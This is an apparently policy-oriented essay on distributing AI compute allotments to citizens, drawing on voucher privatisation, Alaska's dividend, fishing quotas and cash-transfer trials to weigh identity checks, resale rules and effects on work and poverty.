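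Regulators in many countries have acted against the project. Kenya suspended it within days of its launch, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the company had collected biometric data unlawfully and ordered it to delete the data. In 2024 Spain, Portugal and Hong Kong ordered it to stop scanning people. In January 2025 Brazil banned payments for scans, on the grounds that people who need money cannot freely consent. Colombia, the Philippines and Thailand ordered it to stop in the autumn of 2025, and Thailand also told it to delete the data of 1.2 million people. World opened in the United States and Britain the same year.

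The company replies that it deletes the photographs and splits the iris codes into encrypted fragments held by separate organisations, so that nobody can reconstruct them. This is a serious answer to the fear of leaks, which matter more for irises than for passwords because people can't change their eyes. It does less to answer the other two objections. In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority ordered the company to let people erase their data, and the company appealed. But if people can erase all their enrolment data, they can enrol again and collect a second share. Brazil's objection to paying for scans would be much stronger against an entitlement worth $1,000 a year.

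A scan also proves only that the right person was present when it was taken. Before World's public launch, traders were reportedly selling verified accounts from Cambodia and Kenya to buyers in China for $30 or less. An account can also remain open after its owner dies. To check for deaths, Alaska buys a list of births and deaths from the state's records office, which cost $15,000 in the financial year 2020, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *FY2022 Governor’s Operating Budget* (2020).

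A national scheme has little need for iris scans, because governments already have identity documents, death records and address checks, and they can prosecute people for cheating, which a private project can't do. Biometric checks can also hurt the people a benefit is meant for. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomly assigned some areas to require fingerprint checks for subsidised food. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not already linked an identity number to their ration card lost about 10 percent of their benefits.

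Using official identity to distribute compute raises a privacy problem that cash does not, because AI companies keep records of what people ask. A government that issued the allotments could learn a lot about its citizens if it could match names to those records. Blind signatures, a cryptographic technique from the 1980s, offer a solution. The agency checks that a person is eligible and signs a voucher without seeing its serial number. The AI company can then confirm that the signature is real, but neither the company nor the agency can tell whose voucher it was.

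## Should people be allowed to sell their share?

Once a government has decided who gets a share, it has to decide what they may do with it. Suppose each share is a compute allotment worth $1,000 a year. A holder could sell this year's allotment and still receive another next January. They could also sell the right to all future allotments, worth about $20,000 at 5 percent interest, and receive nothing more. Or they could borrow against that right, for example by taking $800 in June from a lender who then collects the next allotment.

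A loan repaid with one year's allotment is in effect an early sale of that allotment. But if the lender can collect allotments until the debt is paid, the borrower could lose decades of them, which is close to selling the right to receive them. Altman suggested that people could resell their share of GPT-7, but he left open which of these sales he would allow.

### Why people might sell, and why a government might stop them

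The simplest argument for allowing sales is that people want different things. Altman's 2025 plan works out to a billion tokens a person each year, which would sell for $1,000 at a dollar per million. A retired farmer may have no use for a billion tokens, while a biology laboratory could use thousands of times as many. If the farmer sells to the laboratory, both are better off. Someone who wants to start a business or move abroad might also prefer $20,000 now to $1,000 a year.

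A ban also doesn't stop people from wanting to sell. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) argued in *Voucher privatization* that trading continues even where it is illegal, and that poor sellers then get very low prices because they cannot compare offers openly. They had advised the Russian government to allow sales, so they were defending their own design, but their point is a good one.

The main worry about letting people sell their share is that those who want money quickly will accept too little. In the early 1990s the US military offered departing soldiers either a lump sum or a series of yearly payments. The economists John Warner and Saul Pleeter found that more than 90 percent of enlisted personnel and over half of officers took the lump sum, even though the yearly payments were better for anyone who could borrow at less than about 17 percent. Buyers can also know more than sellers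 about what a share will be worth. This is especially likely with AI because the obvious buyers are the companies that build it.

Some of the harm from selling falls on people other than the sellers. Trammell and Ho raise the risk that a few owners will gain undue political power. Sellers who run out of money may also turn to the state for help, so taxpayers pay twice. Hammond expected recipients to protect the fund, but those who have sold their right have no reason to.

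### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

In October 1992 the Russian government began offering every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles, for a fee of about 5 cents. People could exchange the voucher for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund, or sell it. Nearly 150 million people could claim one, and by the end of January 1993 the government had distributed almost 97 percent of the vouchers. Within two months the market price had fallen to 60 percent below face value.

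By June 1993 people had spent about 15 million vouchers, worth less than $10 each, on roughly 3 percent of the shares in Russian industry. Boycko et al. (1993) calculated that these prices valued all of Russian industry at about $5 billion, or $34 a citizen. The same prices valued ZIL, a maker of trucks and limousines with 103,000 employees and a large piece of land in Moscow, at $16 million. The estimate leaves out the oil and gas companies, which were worth the most and which the government had not yet privatised.

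Most Russians did not sell their privatization vouchers. In a poll near the end of the programme, reported in The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*, 30 percent had sold, 46 percent had invested, 12 percent had given their vouchers away and 12 percent had done nothing with them. Those who invested did not necessarily do better than those who sold. Some unlicensed funds collapsed, and their directors disappeared with the money. People who would have chosen one of those funds were better off selling their vouchers for a few dollars.

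The amount people got for their vouchers also depended heavily on when they sold. The price rose to nearly 50,000 rubles in March 1994 and fell to 20,000 by 1 June, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*. A week later it rose by almost 16,000 rubles in one day, after the mayor of Moscow ended a dispute with the privatisation ministry. Inflation exaggerates the rise over the two years, but a family that needed money in May got much less than one that could wait until mid-June.

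The resale of vouchers probably concentrated ownership less than insiders' privileges did. In 78 percent of the companies that had registered for privatisation by July 1993, workers and managers had chosen an option that let them buy 51 percent of the shares at a very low price. Managers then bought more shares from their workers. Investment funds collected only 23 percent of all vouchers, and the 50 largest funds held about 12 percent.

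Czechoslovakia banned the sale of vouchers. Each adult could buy a booklet of 1,000 voucher points for about $34 and bid the points for shares. The five largest investment funds nevertheless ended up managing 38 percent of the points in the first round, and all funds together managed 72 percent, according to studies collected in *Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance* (Fitzsimmons, 2002). So ownership became far more concentrated in funds there than where people could sell their vouchers.

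The Czech ban applied only to selling vouchers. People could still exchange their voucher points for shares in a fund, and they could sell shares afterwards. The most aggressive fund group, Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with the university, promised customers at least ten times the cost of the voucher booklet after a year and a day. In effect, it was offering to buy the vouchers and pay later. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, later left the country, and a Czech court convicted him of fraud in his absence in 2010.

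Ownership kept concentrating after the programme ended. Kočenda's *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* followed 645 of the privatised Czech companies and found that the largest owner's average stake rose from 38.9 percent in 1996 to 52 percent in 1999.

Large shareholders can be useful because they have a reason to watch the managers. Boycko and his co-authors considered this a major advantage of letting Russians sell their vouchers, since investors could buy them up and bid for large blocks of shares. One investor acquired 6 percent of the Vladimir Tractor Works and tried to remove its chief executive. He failed but got a seat on the board. Kočenda found less encouraging results for Czech companies, where changes in ownership concentration alone did not explain performance.

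### Alaska Native corporations

Congress tried a much stricter ban on sales in Alaska. In 1971 it settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by transferring about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion to new corporations owned by Native shareholders. Roughly 79,000 people enrolled, and each could receive up to 100 shares in a regional corporation and another 100 in a village corporation, according to *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. That is about 550 acres of land per shareholder.

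The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA) barred shareholders from selling for 20 years. From December 1991 they would have been free to sell to anyone, and Native leaders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and get their land. The Alaska Federation of Natives campaigned to extend the ban. The US Department of the Interior opposed the extension, preferring individual rights to group rights (Schneider 2024, *The 1991 Amendments to ANCSA*). Congress passed it in late 1987, with a vote of 397 to 9 in the House, and it became law in February 1988.

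Under the U.S. Code's *Title 43*, the ban now lasts until a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. Ending it takes a majority of all the voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the ban. If a proposal fails, the board generally must wait five years to try again, or two years if shareholders petition for a vote.

The ban also covers indirect ways of selling. Shareholders cannot pledge the stock for a loan, creditors cannot seize it, and a bankruptcy court cannot count it as an asset, according to *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*. Shareholders can leave shares to their heirs or give them to certain relatives. If the shares pass to someone who is neither a Native nor a descendant of one, the shares no longer carry votes.

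Patricia Mack Bryan, a White House lawyer, raised serious objections in a memo. She complained about "save the Natives from themselves" provisions that Congress would never impose on ordinary companies (Bryan (1988), in *Enrolled Bill H.R. 278*). Shareholders had been promised since 1971 that they could sell at a fair price in 1991, and she thought the government might have to compensate them for breaking that promise. She also reported that officials suspected support for the bill came from the corporations' boards rather than ordinary members. That is plausible, because managers have less to fear from shareholders who can't sell to a rival.

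The ban has kept the land with its Native owners, which was its main purpose, but it also prevents shareholders from selling their stakes in failing companies. The 13th Regional Corporation, set up for Natives who lived outside Alaska, received money but no land, and it has been insolvent since 2007, according to GAO. Its shareholders could not sell while their shares were still worth something. This risk is greatest for people whose whole stake is in one company, so a permanent stake that nobody may sell should be in a broad fund.

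Permanent shares also leave out people born later. Only Natives alive on 18 December 1971 received them, and children born after that date had to wait to inherit. By 2012 the shareholders of five of the 13 regional corporations had voted to issue new shares to younger people, which reduces the dividend on existing shares. Alaska's oil dividend avoids the problem because each child qualifies at birth instead of having to inherit a share.

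### Tavan Tolgoi: selling shares back to the government

In 2011 the Mongolian government set aside a fifth of the state coal company, Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, for the country's citizens. Each person was due 1,072 shares. A planned sale of shares on foreign stock exchanges would have created a market for them, but the government kept postponing it, so the government was the only large buyer.

Mongolia's government bought back citizens' shares in the coal company Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi twice, both times shortly before a parliamentary election. In 2012 it valued a full holding at about 1 million togrogs (around $750), and people could choose to take cash. In 2016 it offered 300,000 togrogs (about $150) for 300 shares. The company paid its first dividend to citizens in late 2020, at 90 togrogs a share, or 96,480 togrogs (about $34) for someone who had kept all 1,072 shares.

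It is unclear whether people who sold their 300 shares in 2016 lost money by doing so. The shares would have earned them 27,000 togrogs in the 2020 dividend. If they had put the 300,000 togrogs from the sale in a bank at 10 percent, less than Mongolian banks were then paying, they would have earned 30,000 togrogs every year from the start. The company has since paid larger dividends in good years for coal, so people who kept their shares may still come out ahead.

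Mongolia's buyback price was high because politicians seeking votes set it. Such buybacks protect sellers from being underpaid, at taxpayers' expense. They resemble the cash promises that Mongolia's parties had been making since 2004, and they gave people a reason to treat their shares as an election payment they had yet to receive.

### Fishing quotas

Fisheries have used tradable shares for longer. Under an individual transferable quota, the government limits the total catch and gives each fisher a percentage of it, which the fisher can use, lease or sell. Before Alaska introduced quotas for halibut in 1995, the season in the main fishing areas had shrunk to two or three days a year because fishers raced to catch the fish. Boats went out in dangerous weather, and processors had to freeze most of the catch. With quotas, the season lasted about eight months and more fish reached customers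 fresh.

Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared 121 fisheries that used tradable catch quotas with more than 11,000 others. By 2003 the quota fisheries were about half as likely to have collapsed. Most of that benefit probably comes from limiting the catch and giving each fisher a secure share, not from the right to sell. Trading lowers costs, because fishers with expensive, half-empty boats sell their quotas to those who can catch the same fish more cheaply.

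Selling also concentrated ownership of the quotas. The number of people who hold halibut quota in Alaska has fallen by roughly half since 1995, even though the rules limit how much one person can own and require many owners to be on board when the fish are caught. Small villages lost quota as residents sold it, and in 2004 the federal government began letting village organisations buy some back.

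In British Columbia's halibut fishery, people who received the first quotas for free went on to collect rent on them. Evelyn Pinkerton and Danielle Edwards found that fishers who leased quota paid its owners more than 70 percent of the catch's value. A young fisher there does the work and pays most of the proceeds to somebody who happened to be fishing when the government handed out the quotas. Permanent compute rights that people could sell would put anyone born after the handout in the same position.

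### Debts and the Alaskan dividend

Alaskans can spend their oil dividend as they like once it arrives, but state law does not let them sell future payments. They can assign them only to a government body. Creditors with a court judgment, however, can take up to 80 percent of the dividend, and for some debts, including child support, the state can take all of it.

This combination weakens the ban on advance sales. A lender who cannot buy next year's dividend can still make a loan, wait for the borrower to default, and collect most of the dividend through a court. This takes longer than a purchase, so it probably discourages some lending. Trammell and Ho point out that Americans cannot legally borrow against their Social Security pensions, and suggest that a government could similarly limit borrowing against a basic income.

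If the law protects the whole payment from creditors, a parent who owes child support could keep the money while the child goes without. A better rule would let courts take part of each year's payment for debts to children and victims of crime, but never let anyone take the right to future payments.

### A model in which capital earns everything

The strongest recent claim against sale comes from economics. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, published in September, compare policies for an economy in which AI can do all essential work. Their production function is:

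Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output, K is physical capital, including chips and robots, and H is human thinking. G combines human thinking with AI software, and F combines the result with machines. The software and the machines are useful only together, because programs need hardware to run on and hardware needs instructions.

As long as some essential tasks still need people, human work stays scarce and earns a stable share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, software grows faster than hardware, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100 percent, and the shares of human work and AI software fall towards zero.

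To measure inequality, Growiec and colleagues use the variance of people's resources, after taking logarithms and dividing by the average. Leaving out the terms for how the three kinds of resources go together, the formula is:

V(total) = s_K² × V(K) + s_H² × V(H) + s_AI² × V(AI)

Each s is a share of national income, and each V is the inequality in who owns that resource. In an invented example, V(K) is 4 and V(H) is 0.5, because capital is spread much less evenly than the ability to work. If capital earns 40 percent of income and people earn 60 percent, total inequality is 0.16 × 4 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 0.82. If capital earns everything, it rises to 4. A government can then reduce inequality only by spreading the ownership of capital or by taxing its income and sharing the proceeds.

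The paper favours universal basic capital, along with a basic income paid from capital taxes. It adds that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, because otherwise the effect on inequality "would collapse". The paper makes this claim in a single sentence and does not derive it from its model. The model has no buyers or sellers, and it assumes that ownership stays as unequal as it was unless the government steps in.

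The claim of "collapse" is too strong for the short run. If 30 percent of people sold their holdings, as in the Russian poll, the other 70 percent would still have theirs. But a permanent right can be sold in any year and the seller never gets it back, so small yearly losses add up. If 3 percent of the remaining holders sold each year, half of the holdings would be gone after about 23 years, so "collapse" may be about right over a lifetime.

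The ban on accumulating could also cause the public's part of the capital stock to shrink. According to the paper, the holdings would keep pace with the capital stock, but companies also grow by selling new shares to investors. If the public started with 30 percent of all capital and new shares added 3 percent to the total every year, the public's part would fall to 15 percent in about 23 years, even if nobody sold anything. The government would have to keep adding shares to the public's holdings, for instance by taking some of each new issue.

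In the model, income from AI software shrinks towards nothing in the long run, so a tax on tokens eventually raises very little. By the same logic, a right to a fixed number of tokens would lose most of its value, while a right to a share of the chips would keep its value.

### Selling the year, keeping the right

These cases support letting people sell the current year's allotment but not the right to future ones. A holder would receive a voucher each January and could use it, sell it or give it away until it expired in December. Courts would not enforce contracts to hand over later vouchers, and creditors could not seize the right to receive them. Someone who sold too cheaply would lose only one year's allotment.

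The ban on selling ahead matters because the discounts can be very large. Suppose a buyer offers cash today for ten years of allotments, each worth $1,000 at present and each due at the end of a year. The buyer wants a 25 percent yearly return and assumes that the value stays the same, so the offer is:

$1,000 × (1 − 1.25^−10) ÷ 0.25 = $3,571

The table shows how the deal turns out for a seller who could otherwise earn 5 percent. If token prices kept falling tenfold a year, as Altman has said they do, a fixed number of tokens could lose value as fast as in the top row. A fixed share of the world's computing capacity could change in value as in the bottom row.

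| Value of each later allotment | All ten, valued today | Cash offer | Seller's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 90 percent a year | $1,053 | $3,571 | +$2,518 |
| Stays at $1,000 | $7,722 | $3,571 | −$4,151 |
| Grows 10 percent a year | $11,847 | $3,571 | −$8,276 |

Few sellers could tell which row they were in, but an AI company could guess much better and would not offer $3,571 to anybody in the top row.

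The ban would hurt some people. Someone with debts at 30 percent interest would gain from the offer even if the allotments kept their value, because clearing those debts is worth more than waiting. Part of the buyer's 25 percent is also a fair charge for risk, since the holder may die or the legislature may cut the scheme, as Alaska's did. The government could help these people by advancing one year's allotment in cash at its own borrowing cost. It should fix the terms in law and offer the advance every year, because Mongolia's buybacks came just before elections.

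Another design keeps citizens out of the compute market. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, in which governments cap the total number of chips and robots and auction permits to build them. Companies could trade the permits freely, and citizens would receive the revenue as a dividend. Compute would still go to whoever valued it most, and nobody could cheat a citizen out of a permit. But the design would not do what Altman's idea was meant to do, which was to give citizens compute of their own to use.

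### Buyers who pool allotments

Even yearly sales could give a few buyers a lot of power. Altman's 2025 plan would distribute 40 percent of the world's tokens. If five buyers gathered 38 percent of those, as the five largest Czech funds did with voucher points, they would control about 15 percent of the world's tokens. But some pooling is useful, because a cancer charity or an art project could do little with one person's allotment, so banning it would defeat part of the purpose.

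The AI companies would be the most worrying buyers. If they could buy back every allotment at a 60 percent discount, they would give up only 16 percent of the value of their output instead of the planned 40 percent. They would also gain when people forgot to use their vouchers. Twelve percent of Russians never used theirs, and at that rate the companies would get back nearly 5 percent of the world's tokens for free.

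A public exchange could deal with much of this. Russia's voucher auctions let people hand in their vouchers and pay the same price as large investors, and fewer than 2 percent of bidders used the more complicated form with a price limit. A compute exchange could do the same for sellers. Holders would tick a box to sell, and everyone would get the same price. Near the end of the year, the exchange would automatically sell any unused vouchers and send their owners the cash. With enough competing buyers, holders would have little reason to accept a private offer far below the exchange price.

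The exchange could also limit how much one buyer may hold. Iceland does this with fishing quotas, letting no company control more than 12 percent of the total. Such limits work only if the exchange knows who controls each buyer, since a company can set up others to buy on its behalf. Unlike fishing quotas, compute vouchers expire, so a large buyer would have to buy its share again every year.

### Misuse when compute changes hands

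AI companies watch for customers who use their models for crime, and they close those customers' accounts. Resale could give a banned customer a way back in. Selling time on the chips is riskier than selling tokens. Tokens come from a model that the company runs, so its filters apply to any buyer, but someone who buys chip time can run any model, including one without safeguards, or train a new one.

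Buyers could also pool chip time to get around rules for large training runs. California's law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of that size would take roughly 28 million chip-hours. If each person received 100 hours a year, a buyer could collect enough from about 280,000 people, none of whom would know what they were contributing to.

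The blind signatures that protect users' privacy make this harder to police, because nobody can trace a voucher back to its first owner. But the company that runs the chips needs to check the person redeeming vouchers, not their first owner. It could accept small amounts from anyone and require identification from customers who redeem thousands. Legal resale may make this easier than a ban would, because legal buyers have their own accounts, while an illegal buyer logs in as the seller and looks like an ordinary customer.

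## How do yearly dividends compare with other cash transfers?

A payment of $1,000 a year is about 3 percent of a typical Alaskan household's income. In the largest recent American trial, $1,000 a month added about 40 percent to the incomes of participants, whose households earned an average of $29,000 a year. Some people might leave a job because of the monthly payment, but hardly anyone could because of the yearly one, so the two test different things.

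The effects of a cash transfer also depend on its frequency, permanence, reach and funding. A family that receives $4,000 every October can make one large purchase with it, while $333 a month is more likely to go on food and rent. People can plan around a payment they expect for life, but they have a reason to keep their jobs if they know it will stop in three years. When everybody in a town receives money, local shops sell more and may hire, which won't happen if the money goes to a few hundred scattered households. A dividend funded by oil costs its recipients nothing directly, whereas one funded by income tax lowers their take-home pay.

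| Payment | Size | Who receives it | How long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | $1,000 in 2025 | Nearly every resident | Since 1982, no end date | State investment fund |
| Eastern Band of Cherokee | About $4,000 a year per adult at first | Enrolled members | Since the 1990s, no end date | Casino profits |
| Iran's transfers | About $45 a month at first | Nearly everybody | Since 2010, losing value | Higher energy prices |
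| OpenResearch's trial | $1,000 a month | 1,000 Americans on low incomes | Three years | Mostly OpenAI |
| GiveDirectly's trial in Kenya | $22.50 a month, or $500 at once | Adults in chosen villages | Two or 12 years, or once | Donors |

### Do people work less?

Nearly every Alaskan gets the dividend, so researchers cannot compare Alaskans who receive it with similar Alaskans who don't. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, instead compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, a method called synthetic control. They chose the weights to match Alaska's employment rate, ages, schooling and industries as closely as possible from 1977 to 1981, before the first dividend. The resulting average combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. If the dividend discouraged work, Alaska's employment rate should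 have fallen below the rate in this combination of states after 1982. Over the next 33 years the two rates differed on average by a tenth of a percentage point.

The share of Alaskan adults working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher than in the comparison mix of other states. The starting level was about 10 percent, and married women accounted for much of the increase. Some people may have cut their hours, and others may have taken a part-time job instead of not working.

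Jones and Marinescu expected a larger effect, because studies of lottery winners suggest that the dividend alone should have lowered the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points. They think Alaskans offset this by spending the money locally, which created jobs. Other research on local spending suggests this would have added back about one point.

The estimated change of a tenth of a point in employment is uncertain, with a margin of error from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3. A fall of 3 points would mean losing nearly one job in twenty. Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980 and spent heavily from oil revenue afterward, and either could have raised employment and hidden a small drop caused by the dividend. Economists who compared Alaskans with one another, using differences in family size and in the yearly amount, found that people worked fewer hours when they received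 more.

OpenResearch's trial had a randomly chosen comparison group, so its results are easier to interpret. The nonprofit lab, which Altman backed, enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020 it paid 1,000 of them $1,000 a month and the rest $50 a month. OpenAI paid $24 million of the nearly $40 million in transfers, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*.

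Vivalt and her colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. They were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job, and they earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. They received $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so they earned about 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received. Guido Imbens and colleagues had found a similar drop, about 11 cents, among lottery winners in Massachusetts. The recipients' partners also cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and did not end up in better jobs.

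A German trial that reported in 2025 found no such drop in working hours. About 120 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years, and both they and the comparison group worked about 40 hours a week. The trial was too small to rule out a drop as large as the American one.

Elsewhere, researchers have found little reduction in work even from large payments. Iran's transfers started at more than a quarter of a median family's income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei followed the same Iranian households before and after the payments began and found no fall in hours or in the share of people working. Women and self-employed men, if anything, worked slightly more, perhaps because the cash helped them run small businesses. But Iranians also faced much higher fuel and bread prices, so many had no real gain in income that would let them work less. Randall Akee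 and colleagues also found no change in work among Cherokee parents who received casino money.

A dividend of Alaska's size has no detectable effect on whether people work, but a payment large enough to cover part of someone's living costs would probably reduce work somewhat in a rich country. An American who earns 13 cents less for each dollar received is still 87 cents better off and has more free time. The lost earnings matter more to the government, which also collects less tax.

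### Poverty and children

Official statistics understate how much the dividend helps poor Alaskans. The Census Bureau's survey does not ask about it by name, many people forget to report it, and the bureau does not record income for children under 15. Berman (2018), in *Resource rents, universal basic income, and poverty among Alaska’s Indigenous peoples*, therefore rebuilt each family's income from the survey records. He removed any dividend that people seemed to have reported, added the correct amount for every eligible person, and compared income with and without the dividend to the official poverty line.

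| Group, 2011 to 2015 | Poor without the dividend | Poor with it |
|---|---|---|
| All Alaskans | 11.4 percent | 9.1 percent |
| Alaska Natives in rural areas | 28.3 percent | 22.2 percent |
| Rural Alaska Native children | 32.9 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Rural Alaska Natives aged 65 and over | 13.3 percent | 7.6 percent |

In 2000, Alaska's dividend cut poverty among rural Alaska Natives nearly in half, from 26.7 to 14.3 percent, but in 2011–15 it cut poverty by only about a fifth. The payment had shrunk relative to incomes, and more families had fallen so far below the poverty line that a dividend could not lift them over it. Part of the drop in the dividend's effect comes from the official poverty measure, which does not count an unmarried partner as family. If it did, the dividend would have reduced the rate from 24.4 to 17.8 percent in 2011–15.

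Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, estimated that since 1990 the dividend has reduced the number of poor Alaskans by 20 to 40 percent. The dividend has barely changed inequality, because rich residents collect it too. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same income and 1 when one person has it all, fell by only 0.02.

These calculations subtract the dividend from income and assume that people would have worked just as much without it, which fits what Jones and Marinescu found. They also leave out what the state would otherwise have done with the money. If the state had spent it on village schools or heating aid, some of the same families would have gained in ways that an income survey does not record.

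The best evidence on how permanent payments affect children comes from the Eastern Band of Cherokee. Researchers had been interviewing 1,420 children in western North Carolina since 1993, about a quarter of them Cherokee, when the tribe opened a casino and began sharing the profits. *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income* notes that the payments are permanent and go to every member. They therefore resemble Alaska's dividend more than any trial does.

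Akee and colleagues compared Cherokee children who were young when the payments began with those who were nearly grown, using non-Cherokee children to account for other changes in the area. Among the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21. It also made children 22 percent less likely to have committed a minor crime at 16 or 17. Parents supervised their children more closely and got on better with them, which the researchers think explains much of the gain.

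Cash may not explain all of the results. The casino also brought jobs and better public services, and the tribe required members to finish high school to collect their savings at 18. That rule gave teenagers a direct reason to stay in school, which an ordinary dividend would not.

American trials have been less encouraging. In July 2025 OpenResearch reported that parents on $1,000 a month spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely, but school records showed little improvement. Another trial, Baby's First Years, gave 1,000 low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month from their child's birth. Its researchers reported in 2025 that at age four the two groups of children did about equally well in language, thinking skills and behaviour. The Cherokee gains appeared in teenagers and young adults, so these children may still benefit, but cash probably won't raise test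 scores within a few years.

Adults who received money in the OpenResearch trial had less stress and went hungry less often in the first year, but both gains had faded by the second and third years, according to the report Futurism quotes. The first year fell during the pandemic, when extra money may have been unusually useful. Outlook India's *Sam Altman Gave $1,000 a Month for Three Years* reports that recipients spent the money mainly on food, housing and transport, and that their physical health and long-term finances did not improve significantly.

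### The weeks after payday

Alaska pays most residents their dividend on a single day in autumn, so researchers can compare spending in the days before and after. The simplest economic theory predicts little change, because Alaskans know months ahead that the dividend is coming and roughly how much it will be, and could spread the extra spending over the year.

Kueng (2018), in *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers*, found that Alaskans spend about 25 cents of each dividend dollar on everyday goods and services within three months. He used account records from some 1,400 Alaskans on a personal finance website and 2,200 users in Washington state, who get no dividend. High earners spent more than half of the dividend, lower earners with savings less than a tenth, and lower earners with few savings about a quarter.

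This is the reverse of the common fear that poor people will waste a windfall. Kueng's explanation is that rich households lose almost nothing by timing their spending carelessly, whereas a dividend is a large enough part of a poor family's budget to be worth planning for. His sample was well off, averaging nearly $100,000 in after-tax income. Using a national survey, he estimated that a household with an average income would spend closer to 10 cents of each dividend dollar.

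Some Alaskans spend their dividend on drink and drugs. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer examined daily police reports in Anchorage from 2000 to 2016 in *Universal Cash and Crime* (2020). Substance-abuse incidents rose 14 percent the day after the payment and stayed 10 percent above normal for four weeks. Property crime fell 8 percent over the same weeks, and violent crime did not change. Over a full year, this amounts to about 1 percent more substance-abuse incidents and 0.6 percent less property crime, according to *PFD study shows little impact on crime* (2019), a summary from ISER, the university institute where the researchers worked. Police reports record arrests and call-outs, so part of the increase could reflect officers watching more closely that week.

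The evidence on deaths is mixed. The economists William Evans and Timothy Moore compared weekly deaths in Alaska with those in other states from 2000 to 2006. Among urban Alaskans, deaths rose 13 percent, or by about four people, in the week of the payment. Evans and Moore thought that people go out and do more when they have money, and that some then have accidents or heart attacks. Deaths dropped in the third week, which suggests that some of these people would have died soon anyway.

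Steedle, Pickett and colleagues (2026) checked this with later records in *Cash transfers do not increase traumatic injury and mortality*. They examined all 43,170 deaths of Alaskan residents within the state from 2009 to 2019 and 36,556 serious injuries treated in its hospitals. They used the 30 days before each payment to predict deaths and injuries in the week after it. The actual numbers were no higher than predicted, either across the state or in its two largest cities. Their method did detect the known increases on New Year's Day and the Fourth of July. But four extra deaths a week is only about one every two days, and a day-by-day comparison could miss a rise that small. Together, the two studies make a large risk unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

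Watson and colleagues found that larger payments were followed by more substance-abuse incidents but not by a larger drop in property crime. They suggest that smaller, more frequent payments might do less harm. Evans and Moore found that deaths also rise after ordinary paydays, including the twice-monthly paydays of American soldiers, which is a reason to doubt that suggestion.

### One large sum or many small ones

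GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, designed a trial in Kenya to compare three kinds of payment. It randomly assigned 195 villages to one of the three and left another 100 without any. Each adult was to receive $22.50 a month for 12 years, the same amount for two years, or $500 at once, according to the charity's *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*. After two years, all three groups had received about the same total, but the 12-year group still had ten years of payments to come.

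People who got $500 at once did best in business, opening more businesses and earning more from them than even those promised $22.50 a month for 12 years, according to OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023). The 12-year payments were worth far more in total, at $3,240 per adult, but a shopkeeper has to buy stock before making any sales, and it takes a long time to save enough from $22.50 a month. Many people in the 12-year villages got round this by joining savings clubs, in which members pool their payments and take turns collecting the whole pot.

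None of the three payments made people idle. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) report in *Universal Basic Income* that people in villages with a basic income worked as much as before, but many moved from wage jobs to self-employment. Those villages had more businesses, with higher revenue and profits, mostly outside farming.

A yearly dividend falls between monthly payments and a lump sum, which is an argument for Alaska's single payment over twelve small ones. The argument is weak in a rich country, because $500 is more than a year's living costs for a Kenyan at the extreme poverty line of about $400 a year, while a comparable sum for a poor American would be well over $10,000. The result also complicates the case against letting people sell future payments, because some would use the money to start a business, though a yearly advance from the government could help them too.

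### The same budget, paid three ways

Equal payments send most of the money to people who are not poor. From 2011 to 2015, Alaska's dividend cost roughly $880 million a year and kept about 17,000 people above the poverty line, or around $52,000 for each of them. That figure understates the dividend's benefits, since the same money also helped people who stayed poor and people just above the line, but it is still a lot to spend if the aim is to reduce poverty.

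Suppose Alaska has $600 million to distribute among 600,000 people, roughly the numbers that Fortune (2025) gives for the 2025 dividend. If 11.4 percent of them are poor, as in Berman's figures, that is 68,400 people. The state could pay everyone $1,000, or pay only the poor $8,772 each.

It could also pay everybody and tax some of it back. With an average income of $50,000 a person, a 2 percent income tax would raise another $1,000 a head. Everybody would then receive $2,000 and pay the tax, so that:

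Net gain = $2,000 − 0.02 × income

| Design | Income of $5,000 | Income of $50,000 | Income of $200,000 | Part of the $600 million that reaches the poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | 11 percent |
| Equal payment and 2 percent tax | +$1,900 | +$1,000 | −$2,000 | 22 percent |
| Payment to the poor only | +$8,772 | 0 | 0 | 100 percent |

The last column assumes that poor people have an average income of $5,000. The tax nearly doubles what they gain, and only people who earn over $100,000 lose money overall. Alaska can't currently do this because it has no income tax.

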